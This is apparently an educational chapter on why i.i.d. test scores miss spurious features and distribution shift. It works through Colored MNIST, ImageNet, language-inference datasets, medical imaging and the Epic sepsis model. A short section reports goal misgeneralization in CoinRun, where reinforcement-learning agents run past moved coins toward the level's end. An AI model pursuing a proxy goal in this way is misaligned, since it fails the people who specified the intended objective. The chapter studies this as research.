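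On an i.i.d. test set, the colour rule scores on average ten points higher than the shape rule, and a larger test set makes this ranking more certain. The shape rule would come out ahead by luck about 3% of the time with 100 test images, and almost never with 1,000.

Let $a$ be the share of images in actual use whose colour agrees with the label. The colour rule scores $a$ and the shape rule scores 75%, so the shape rule is better when $a$ is below 75%. The shape rule would already score higher if slightly more than 13% of the images came from the reversed environment and the rest from the training environments.

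Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on these images. The table gives averages over ten runs, with the two ideal rules for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy on the training data (%) | Accuracy with colours reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grayscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Colour rule | 85 | 10 |
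| Shape rule | 75 | 75 |

The first column shows training accuracy, not accuracy on an i.i.d. test set. With ordinary training, the network reached 87.4%, which is more than any model could average on new images. It must have memorised some of the randomly reversed labels as well as using colour, so it overfitted to both the training sample and the distribution.

The network did not rely on colour alone, or it would have scored about 10% on the reversed images. It scored 17.1%, as would be expected if it followed shape on about one in nine of the images where shape and colour disagree. Such a network would score about 84% on an i.i.d. test set, still nine points above the shape rule.

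### How invariant risk minimization finds the shape

Invariant risk minimization uses the fact that colour is more reliable in one training environment than in the other. It looks for features that call for the same classifier in every environment. In the practical version, the model $\Phi$ turns each image into a score, and training minimises

$$\sum_{e}\Big(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big),$$

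where $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$. The second term is a penalty, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty is large if multiplying all the scores by some number $w$ slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in that environment.

Suppose a model's score is its log-odds for label 1. If the model uses colour, the best score for a red digit is $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or 2.2, in one environment and $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or 1.4, in the other. No single score is best in both, so the penalty cannot be zero in both. If the model uses shape, the best score is $\ln(0.75/0.25)$, or 1.1, in both environments, and the penalty is zero at that score.

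The method therefore requires a record of which environment each example came from. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that developers usually shuffle their data before splitting it, which makes the training and test sets alike but destroys this information. The method also did not completely remove the influence of colour, since its accuracy still fell by about four points when the colours were reversed, while the grayscale network's accuracy hardly changed.

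A developer who chose between these models by i.i.d. accuracy would pick the ordinary network, which fails when the colours are reversed.

### Why equal scores cannot separate two rules

In Colored MNIST, the wrong rule scores higher than the right one on the i.i.d. test set, but in some other datasets the two score the same. Suppose two rules $f$ and $g$ give the same answer for every input that the training distribution can produce. Every example in an i.i.d. test set comes from that distribution, so $f$ and $g$ get the same score, however many examples there are. On other inputs, one could always be right and the other always wrong.

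The argument hardly changes if the rules disagree on a few inputs. If they disagree with probability $\delta$ on the training distribution, then

$$|L_{\mathcal{D}}(f)-L_{\mathcal{D}}(g)|\leq\delta,$$

while their losses on the deployment distribution can differ by up to 1. Suppose the rules disagree on one image in 10,000. A test set of 10,000 images then has a 37% chance of containing no such image, and a single one would change the score by only 0.01 percentage points.

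Adding test examples does not help. Using a million examples instead of 10,000 would narrow the 95% margin from 1.4 points to 0.14, but that margin applies to the loss on the population the test set was drawn from, not to the loss once the spurious pattern no longer holds. The narrower margin can mislead by making the score look more trustworthy.

The stars and moons described earlier are an example of this. Geirhos and colleagues use it to sort decision rules into four levels, each a subset of the one before.

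| Level | Rules it contains | A rule that gets this far but no further |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All possible rules | Answer "star" whenever there is a white pixel |
| 2 | Rules that work on the training images | Look up each training image in a stored table |
| 3 | Rules that also work on an i.i.d. test set | Go by position |
| 4 | The intended rule, which also works on suitably changed data | None, since going by shape is the intended rule |

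An i.i.d. test set exposes overfitting to the sample because a rule that works only on the training examples will fail on new ones from the same distribution. A rule that relies on a spurious feature can pass this test as well as one that relies on the intended features. Telling the two apart takes data that differ from the training data in a relevant way. For example, images with random object sizes would expose a rule that counts white pixels, but not one that relies on position.

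The training data also does not show which rule is intended. Geirhos and colleagues write that this is "in the eye of the beholder", although people usually have clear expectations. Someone who wanted to sort pictures by position would consider the network's rule correct and the shape rule a shortcut.

### Why training favours such features

Spurious features are predictive. In Colored MNIST, for example, a model that ignores colour loses ten points of accuracy on the training distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) describes a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks around lesions they considered cancerous, perhaps using information that the photograph does not contain. The marks therefore improve accuracy on an i.i.d. test set, but they would be missing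 if the network were used to help make the initial diagnosis.

Spurious features can also be easier to learn than the intended ones. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Beyond Distribution Shift* by training a ResNet-18 on pairs of pictures, one stacked above the other. The lower picture was the intended feature and the upper one was the spurious feature, and each predicted the label perfectly in training. The researchers then blanked out the upper picture to see whether the network could use the lower one alone.

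They measured difficulty by prediction depth. At each layer of the network, they classified an image by comparing its features at that layer with those of known examples. Prediction depth is the number of layers before this classification stops changing. Handwritten digits had an average depth of 2.2, coats and dresses 3.9, Japanese characters 5.0, and photographs of airplanes and cars 6.8.

| Upper picture (spurious) | Lower picture (intended) | Easier to learn | Validation accuracy (%) | Accuracy with upper picture blank (%) |
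|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane or car | Coat or dress | Lower | 99.12 | 98.95 |
| Digit | Coat or dress | Upper | 99.95 | 50.75 |
| Airplane or car | Japanese character | Lower | 98.91 | 98.30 |
| Digit | Japanese character | Upper | 99.97 | 50.48 |

When the upper picture was easier, the network learned almost nothing useful from the lower one, and its accuracy with the upper picture blanked out was close to the 50% expected from guessing. A blank half is an unusual input, but it did little harm when the lower picture was easier. In both comparisons, the networks that failed had higher validation accuracy.

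How easy a feature is to learn depends on the network's design and how it is trained. Geirhos and colleagues note that a fully connected network learned the positions of the stars and moons, but that a convolutional network would not have, because it applies the same filters everywhere in the image. They also say that the usual loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

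These two explanations do not cover every case. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks in which the intended features predict the label perfectly and a straight boundary separates the classes, while the spurious feature is only partly predictive. A classifier has no obvious reason to use the spurious feature in such a task, but a linear classifier did so when they added one to a handwritten-digit task. The more strongly the feature correlated with the label in training, the worse the classifier did when they reversed the correlation.

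Nagarajan and colleagues trace such failures to two kinds of skew in the training data, one geometric and one statistical. A small calculation shows how an uneven mix of examples can have this effect. Let the label $y$ be −1 or 1. A shape feature $x_1$ always equals $y$, and a background feature $x_2$ equals $y$ in 90% of the examples and $-y$ in the rest. Train a linear classifier $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ by gradient descent on the logistic loss, starting with both weights at zero. The first step changes each weight in proportion to the average of $y$ times its feature:

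$$\mathbb{E}[yx_1]=1,\qquad \mathbb{E}[yx_2]=0.9-0.1=0.8.$$

After one step, the background has 80% as much weight as the shape, although the shape alone would be enough. Further training reduces the background's relative weight only slowly, because examples that the classifier already gets right have less and less influence. The classifier still labels every case in this example correctly, but in a photograph that shows the animal's shape less clearly, the remaining weight on the background could determine the label.

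### Underspecification

In the skin-lesion case, the task itself pushes every accurate model towards the spurious feature. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. They distinguish it from underspecification, in which the same training procedure could produce many models with similar held-out accuracy, some of which may not use the intended features. If the developer looks only at held-out accuracy, it is a matter of chance whether the resulting model uses the intended features.

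A model of an epidemic shows how this happens even when the equations are exactly right. In the standard version, each infected person passes on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows exponentially at the rate

$$r=\beta-\frac{1}{D}.$$

Early case counts determine only the growth rate $r=\beta-1/D$, so any pair of $\beta$ and $D$ with the same $r$ fits them equally well. For example, $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ and $\beta=0.25$ with $D=20$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. The share of the population infected at the peak is $1-(1+\ln R)/R$, where $R=\beta D$, which is about 5% for the first pair and 48% for the second. Held-out case counts from the same early weeks cannot show which forecast is right. In simulations by D'Amour and colleagues, the result depended on the starting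 value of $D$ in the fitting procedure.

To look for the same problem in image classifiers, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial weights and other random choices in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had already been trained on 300 million other images. They tested all the copies on distorted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings.

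| Test images | ResNet-50, mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between copies (points) | BiT, mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between copies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 | 86.2 | 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 | 55.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 | 46.2 | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 | 51.5 | 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 | 72.3 | 0.2 |
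| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 | 52.0 | 0.5 |

The accuracy of the copies of ResNet-50 varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If their accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically be about 11 percentage points apart. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the distorted ones.

Underspecification explains why accuracy differs between copies, but it doesn't explain most of the drop in accuracy, which all the copies share. Even an unusually good copy of ResNet-50 would lose about 50 points on pixelated images, so choosing the best seed would not remove the weakness.

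Models with equal scores also behaved differently on ordinary images. Two copies of ResNet-50 had almost identical accuracies on the ImageNet test set, but they gave different answers on 16% of its images and on 51% of the images in ObjectNet.

Linear models can have this problem too. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so replacing one with another from the same group barely changes a model's accuracy. The models did about equally well on held-out people from the mostly British training population, but their performance varied much more on people from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups of people was 0.135.

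Test scores can also favour the wrong network design. In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) trained six designs to classify faces as male or female, using photographs in which hair colour was linked to the label. On test images drawn from the same distribution as the training data, all six were between 98.7% and 99.8% accurate. On images where the link was changed, accuracy fell to between 22% and 38%, well below guessing. DenseNet-121 fell from first place to fifth, while VGG-11 rose from last to second. With only six designs and such small differences in the original scores, some of this change in ranking may be due to chance. Studies that compare many models over a wider range of accuracy often find a more stable ranking.

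### Bird feeders in ImageNet

Colored MNIST contains a spurious feature that researchers added deliberately. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for spurious features that had entered ImageNet by accident. They focused on harmful ones, meaning features that are enough to make a classifier name an object even when the object is absent.

They started with the internal features that a classifier computes just before its final answer. For each class, they used principal component analysis to find the main ways these features vary between training images. They then generated an image that strongly activated each component, starting from a plain grey picture. A human reviewer marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the object and the training images that most activated the component showed the same thing.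 Reviewing all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

One spurious feature in ImageNet is the bird feeder in the hummingbird class. About 15% of the training images for that class show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Researchers collected photographs of feeders without hummingbirds, and four ImageNet classifiers labelled them "hummingbird". Some also labelled photographs of bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. The classifiers made similar mistakes with other classes, labelling graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas.

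According to Neuhaus and colleagues, monitoring test performance cannot detect this kind of error. Photographs of feeders without hummingbirds do not belong to any of the 1,000 classes, so the test set does not normally include them. A classifier can therefore label every empty feeder a hummingbird without lowering its test score. The test set is more informative when two classes share a feature. For example, water jets appear more often in pictures of fireboats than of fountains, and classifiers mistake many fountains for fireboats. These mistakes lower the test score, but the score alone does not show their cause.

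To compare models, the researchers built Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 images for each of 100 spurious features, all showing the feature without the object. A model's spurious score is how often it gives the class a higher probability for a random image of the real object than for a random image with only the spurious feature, averaged over the 100 classes. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

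| Model | Data used before or for ImageNet training | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Spurious score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | ImageNet only | 81.1 | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet only | 84.8 | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet only | 87.1 | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet with about 21,000 classes | 87.0 | 0.910 |
| ConvNeXt-L with CLIP | Two billion captioned web images | 87.8 | 0.879 |
| ViT-L with CLIP | Two billion captioned web images | 88.2 | 0.912 |

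When both were trained on ImageNet alone, ConvNeXt-L was almost four points more accurate than ViT-B, but its spurious score was lower. Training on the larger version of ImageNet helped, probably because it has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders. The CLIP vision-language models, which first learned to match pictures with captions, also relied on spurious features despite their far larger training set.

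These scores describe unusually difficult cases, because the dataset includes an image only if at least two of four chosen classifiers mislabelled it. One of the four was a smaller ConvNeXt, which may lower the scores of the larger ConvNeXt models in the table. The dataset also does not show how often feeders without birds would appear in actual use.

Neuhaus and colleagues found more direct evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to these errors when they changed the classifiers so that the spurious components could no longer raise a class's score. This improved VOLO-D5's spurious score from 0.882 to 0.907, while its ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.1%.

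### Clues in language-inference data

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To create large datasets, researchers showed online workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. The workers' habits left clues to the label in the hypotheses, and researchers call these clues annotation artefacts.

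Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier to predict the label from the hypothesis alone, without the premise needed to know whether the hypothesis follows. The classifier was still right on 67.0% of the test examples in SNLI, a dataset based on photo captions, where always giving the most common answer would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI, which draws on more varied texts, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common answer.

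The clues come from the quick ways workers found to write hypotheses. To contradict a caption, they often used words such as "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". Neutral hypotheses often added a purpose or a cause and tended to be longer. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their sample answers included "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose clause. The same kind of workers wrote the training and test examples, so both sets contain the clues.

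This happens in more than two datasets. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), Poliak and others found that models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common answer on six of ten natural language inference datasets.

A classifier that succeeds without the premise shows that a model could use the clues, but not that stronger models do. Gururangan and colleagues divided the test examples into easy ones, which their simple classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues. The gap is consistent with this, but a model that compared the sentences properly might also score higher on the easy examples,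 because their wording is more typical.

Deleting the easy examples might not solve the problem. If researchers removed every contradiction that contains the word "no", the word would remain only in the other two classes and would become a clue that the answer is not "contradiction".

Another pattern is that a hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise usually follows from it. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. If the three labels are equally common, a model that answers "entailment" for every such hypothesis is right about 96% of the time. The rule fails when the words change roles. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor.

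McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, tested whether models had learned this rule. They trained 100 copies of BERT, an early large language model, on MultiNLI. The copies started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples. Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI's development set, which was not used in training.

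On sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. A copy that scored 0% answered "entailment" every time, as the word-overlap rule predicts. Random guessing would score 50%, because the test has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Even the best copies were therefore unreliable, and results on the development set did not reveal that others would always be wrong on these pairs.

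D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in how strongly BERT models linked professions with gender. They trained 100 models to judge how similar two sentences are, starting from five separately pre-trained copies of BERT. On the ordinary test, the models' judgements correlated about equally well with people's, at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers also measured whether each model rated sentences about a profession as more similar to sentences about a woman or about a man. The correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. The ordinary test scores could not be used to identify which models relied more on gender.

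### An agent that goes right instead of to the coin

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts on the far left, has to avoid obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin on the far right. Researchers can have a computer generate as many new levels as they like, but as long as the coin is always on the right, they can't use those levels to tell whether an agent is heading for the coin or for the right-hand end.

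In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the usual levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities under the new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal. The behaviour would fit either "move right" or a rule such as "go to the wall at the end", but further experiments supported "move right".

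Without a baseline score for comparison, even a test with moved coins can make it seem that an agent has partly learned the intended goal. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that only ran and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%. Most of the agent's successes may therefore have come from coins that lay in its path, and the small difference from its greater skill at avoiding obstacles.

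When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents reached moved coins much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was enough to make agents go to coins elsewhere in the level too.

The amount of variation needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

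In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line, so the agent could find it equally well by colour or by shape. The researchers then offered a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned to follow colour. Testing it in new mazes with yellow lines would not have revealed this preference, because following either feature would still have led to the reward.

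## When deployment data differ from the test data

A shortcut does no harm as long as the feature it relies on keeps predicting the label. A classifier that uses grass to identify cows works well for cows on a farm but fails for cows on a beach. How much performance a model loses in deployment depends on how the deployment distribution $\mathcal{Q}$ differs from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution the test set was drawn from, and some differences hurt even a model without shortcuts.

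### Three kinds of shift

Write $p(x,y)$ for the probability of input $x$ and label $y$ together under $\mathcal{D}$, and $q(x,y)$ for the same probability under $\mathcal{Q}$. A joint probability splits into factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y).$$

Researchers name a shift after the factor that changes.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
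|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $p(x)$, the mix of inputs | $p(y\mid x)$ | A digit reader meets more hurried handwriting, but any given image still shows the same digit |
| Label shift | $p(y)$, how common each label is | $p(x\mid y)$ | Flu is rarer in summer, but people who have it show the same symptoms |
| Concept shift, or concept drift | $p(y\mid x)$, the label that goes with an input | Often $p(x)$ | A lender starts to count four missed months as a default instead of three |

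A change in one factor usually changes others. When flu becomes rarer, a patient with a cough and a fever is less likely to have it, so $p(y\mid x)$ changes too. The names are therefore most useful for stating what stays fixed.

Cows on a beach are a covariate shift under these definitions, because a photo of a cow on sand still shows a cow. Only the relation between the ground and the label has changed. Hu and colleagues consider covariate shift too narrow a description and look separately at features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the background. The backgrounds can change, as when a model trained on photos of pets in cages and at home is given photos of pets on snow. They can also stay the same while their relation to the label changes.

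### Estimating deployment loss from the test set

If a developer knows how the two distributions differ, the old test set can sometimes still give the right answer. The deployment loss is an average over $q$. Multiplying and dividing by $p$ turns it into an average over the test distribution, in which each example has a weight:

$$L_{\mathcal{Q}}(f)=\sum_{x,y}q(x,y)\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[w(x,y)\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]\big],\qquad w(x,y)=\frac{q(x,y)}{p(x,y)}.$$

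The weight $w$ is called the density ratio, and the method is called importance weighting. An example that is ten times as common in deployment as in the test data gets a weight of ten. The weight simplifies to $q(x)/p(x)$ under covariate shift and to $q(y)/p(y)$ under label shift, which requires only the frequency of each label.

The earlier classifier tells cows from camels by the ground alone. In the test set, 5% of the photographs show an animal on the other animal's usual ground, compared with 50% in use. Each of these unusual photographs gets a weight of 0.5/0.05, or 10, and each usual one gets a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The classifier misclassifies every unusual photograph and no others, so its weighted error is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, or 50%, which is its true error in use.

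The method breaks down if the test set contains no unusual photographs. Every test image is then one the classifier gets right, and the weighted error is zero whatever the weights. The formula divides by $p(x,y)$, so it needs $p$ to be positive wherever $q$ is. Let $N$ be the cases that occur in use but never under the test distribution. The full deployment loss is

$$L_{\mathcal{Q}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[w\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y]\big]+\Pr_{\mathcal{Q}}[N]\cdot L_{\mathcal{Q}}(f\mid N).$$

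The test set gives no information about the error rate on cases missing from it, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If those cases make up half of actual use, the total error rate is uncertain by 50 percentage points.

Cases that are rare in the test set cause a milder form of the same problem. If 10 of the 10,000 test images show the unusual pairing, each gets a weight of about 500, so one more mistake on these images raises the estimated error by five percentage points. Concept shift can also make the weights useless. A customer who missed exactly three months is now labeled "repaid", but no such customer has that label in the old test set, so the lender has to relabel the data.

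Importance weighting also requires some knowledge of the deployment distribution, which developers often lack. A later section covers ways to estimate deployment accuracy without labels.

### Rare conditions and false alarms

Label shift can ruin a classifier's usefulness without changing its accuracy. Suppose a test for a disease has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of the people who have the disease. Its specificity is also 90%, so it clears 90% of the people who don't. Precision is the share of flagged people who really have the disease. If a share $\pi$ of all the people tested have it,

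$$\text{precision}=\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Developers often build test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative cases. Suppose they test a model for detecting a disease on 500 sick people and 500 healthy ones. It flags 450 of the sick people and 50 of the healthy ones, so its precision is 90%. In use, perhaps only 2% of people have the disease. Of 1,000 people, the model then flags 18 of the 20 who are sick and 98 of the 980 who are healthy. Only 18 of the 116 people it flags are sick, a precision of about 16%, although its accuracy is 90% in both settings.

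Importance weighting gives the same result. Positive test cases get a weight of 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, and negative ones 0.98/0.5, or 1.96. The 450 correct alarms then count as 18 and the 50 false ones as 98.

The calculation assumes that sick people look the same in the test set and in deployment. If the test set came from a hospital ward and sick people in deployment have milder disease, sensitivity will probably fall as well, and reweighting the test set by label will not show the drop.

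Medical studies often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which label shift does not change. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Because AUROC compares positives with negatives, it does not depend on how many there are of each, so it can stay the same even when false alarms become much more common. But if a model's AUROC differs between two hospitals by more than chance would explain, something other than the frequency of the disease must differ between them.

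### When a shortcut starts to cost something

Suppose a model recognises the animal itself in 80% of photographs and goes by the ground in the other 20%, where the animal is small or half hidden. If the ground matches the animal in a share $a$ of those photographs, the model's error is

$$0.2\,(1-a).$$

Because $a$ is 100% in the collected data, the shortcut causes no errors on the test set, while a model that guessed in the unclear cases would have an error of 10%. A developer who compares the two models on the test set will keep the one with the shortcut. If $a$ falls to 50% in use, the two models do equally well, and if it falls to 10%, the shortcut raises the error to 18%.

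The face classifiers of Hu and colleagues show how much the drop in accuracy depends on the kind of change. In one experiment, the networks learned to tell men from women using only people with black or blond hair, with hair colour unrelated to the label. They averaged 97.9% accuracy on new faces with those hair colours and 87.8% on people with brown or grey hair, a drop of about ten points. Changing the link between hair colour and label, as in the previous section's experiment, lowered accuracy by an average of 71 points. A similar drop occurred on a version of Colored MNIST with four colours, where accuracy fell almost to zero.

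### Pneumonia at three hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is a well-known medical example. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%).

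The researchers trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together. At these two hospitals, they put all of each patient's images in only one of the training, tuning and test sets. They used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUROC for pneumonia.

| Training images | NIH test images | Mount Sinai test images | Both sets of test images pooled | Indiana |
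|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from those hospitals, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Overfitting to the training sample cannot explain the gap, because both scores come from patients outside the training data.

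A large part of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. Of all the X-rays from these two hospitals, 91% of those with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. A rule that uses only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, has an AUROC of about (0.91 + 0.80)/2, or 0.86, when ties count as half. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule on the test images.

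The networks could easily have learned this rule. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but much of the rest of the image also gave the hospital away. On average, nearly three quarters of the regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

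The pooled test score of 0.931 overstated the network's ability to find pneumonia, so the drop to 0.815 in Indiana does not show that this ability declined there. When the same network was tested within each of the two hospitals that supplied its training data, where knowing the hospital is no help, it scored only 0.733 and 0.805. It did at least as well in Indiana as at either of them.

To see whether the difference in pneumonia rates caused this, the researchers drew five samples of 10,000 patients from each hospital. In every sample, 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, but the split between the hospitals varied.

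| Pneumonia rate at NIH (%) | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai (%) | AUROC, pooled test set | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal rates, the pooled score was almost the same as the Indiana score. The more the rates differed, the better the networks did on the pooled test, and the worse they tended to do in Indiana. This is strong evidence that unequal rates inflate the pooled score, but weaker evidence that they also make a network worse elsewhere. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so each of its scores has a margin of error of about 0.09, as large as the biggest difference in the last column.

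The hospitals differed in several ways at once. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used for patients too ill to move, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai images were also labeled positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so the definition of a positive case differed as well as the patients.

Because pneumonia was rare in Indiana, nearly all alarms there were also false. With the cutoff set to catch about 95% of cases, the network trained on both hospitals had a precision of 49% at Mount Sinai and 1.3% in Indiana. Precision would have dropped to just under 2% even if sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their Mount Sinai values, so label shift accounts for nearly all of the fall.

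Training and testing at a single hospital would not remove such clues. A network could distinguish X-rays from Mount Sinai's emergency department and its inpatient wards with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with inverted colours. Some shortcuts would also survive a test at another hospital. Many X-rays of a collapsed lung show the chest tube used to treat it, so a network that detects tubes could score well everywhere and miss untreated patients.

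According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, research presented in December 2025 found that some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another, even though their average performance there looked good. The researchers used an algorithm to search for such groups of patients, so the figure shows how large one can be, not how a typical group fares.

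### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a model that warns staff when a patient seems likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

Outside researchers found much lower figures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2021 validation by Andrew Wong and others, which covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the chosen cutoff, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct. The review's pooled AUROC, from three studies with 922,754 patients, was 0.65.

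Part of the gap comes from the labels. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a member of the 2021 team who said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. Epic and the team had therefore tested the model against different definitions of sepsis. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by using what the staff knew.

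The model's performance also depended on the patients. One study in the meta-analysis covered nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals with the most sepsis, about 12% of patients at each, had the two lowest values. Since label shift alone leaves AUROC unchanged, the patients with sepsis, those without it, or both must have looked different there. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 across published validations.

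In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can adjust using their own past data. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, using the scores it produced in real time. For the table, they set each system's cutoff so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

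| Health system | Sepsis rate (%) | AUROC | Cutoff score | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1 | 0.82 | 14 | 13 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4 | 0.85 | 29 | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5 | 0.90 | 37 | 25 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8 | 0.92 | 35 | 20 |

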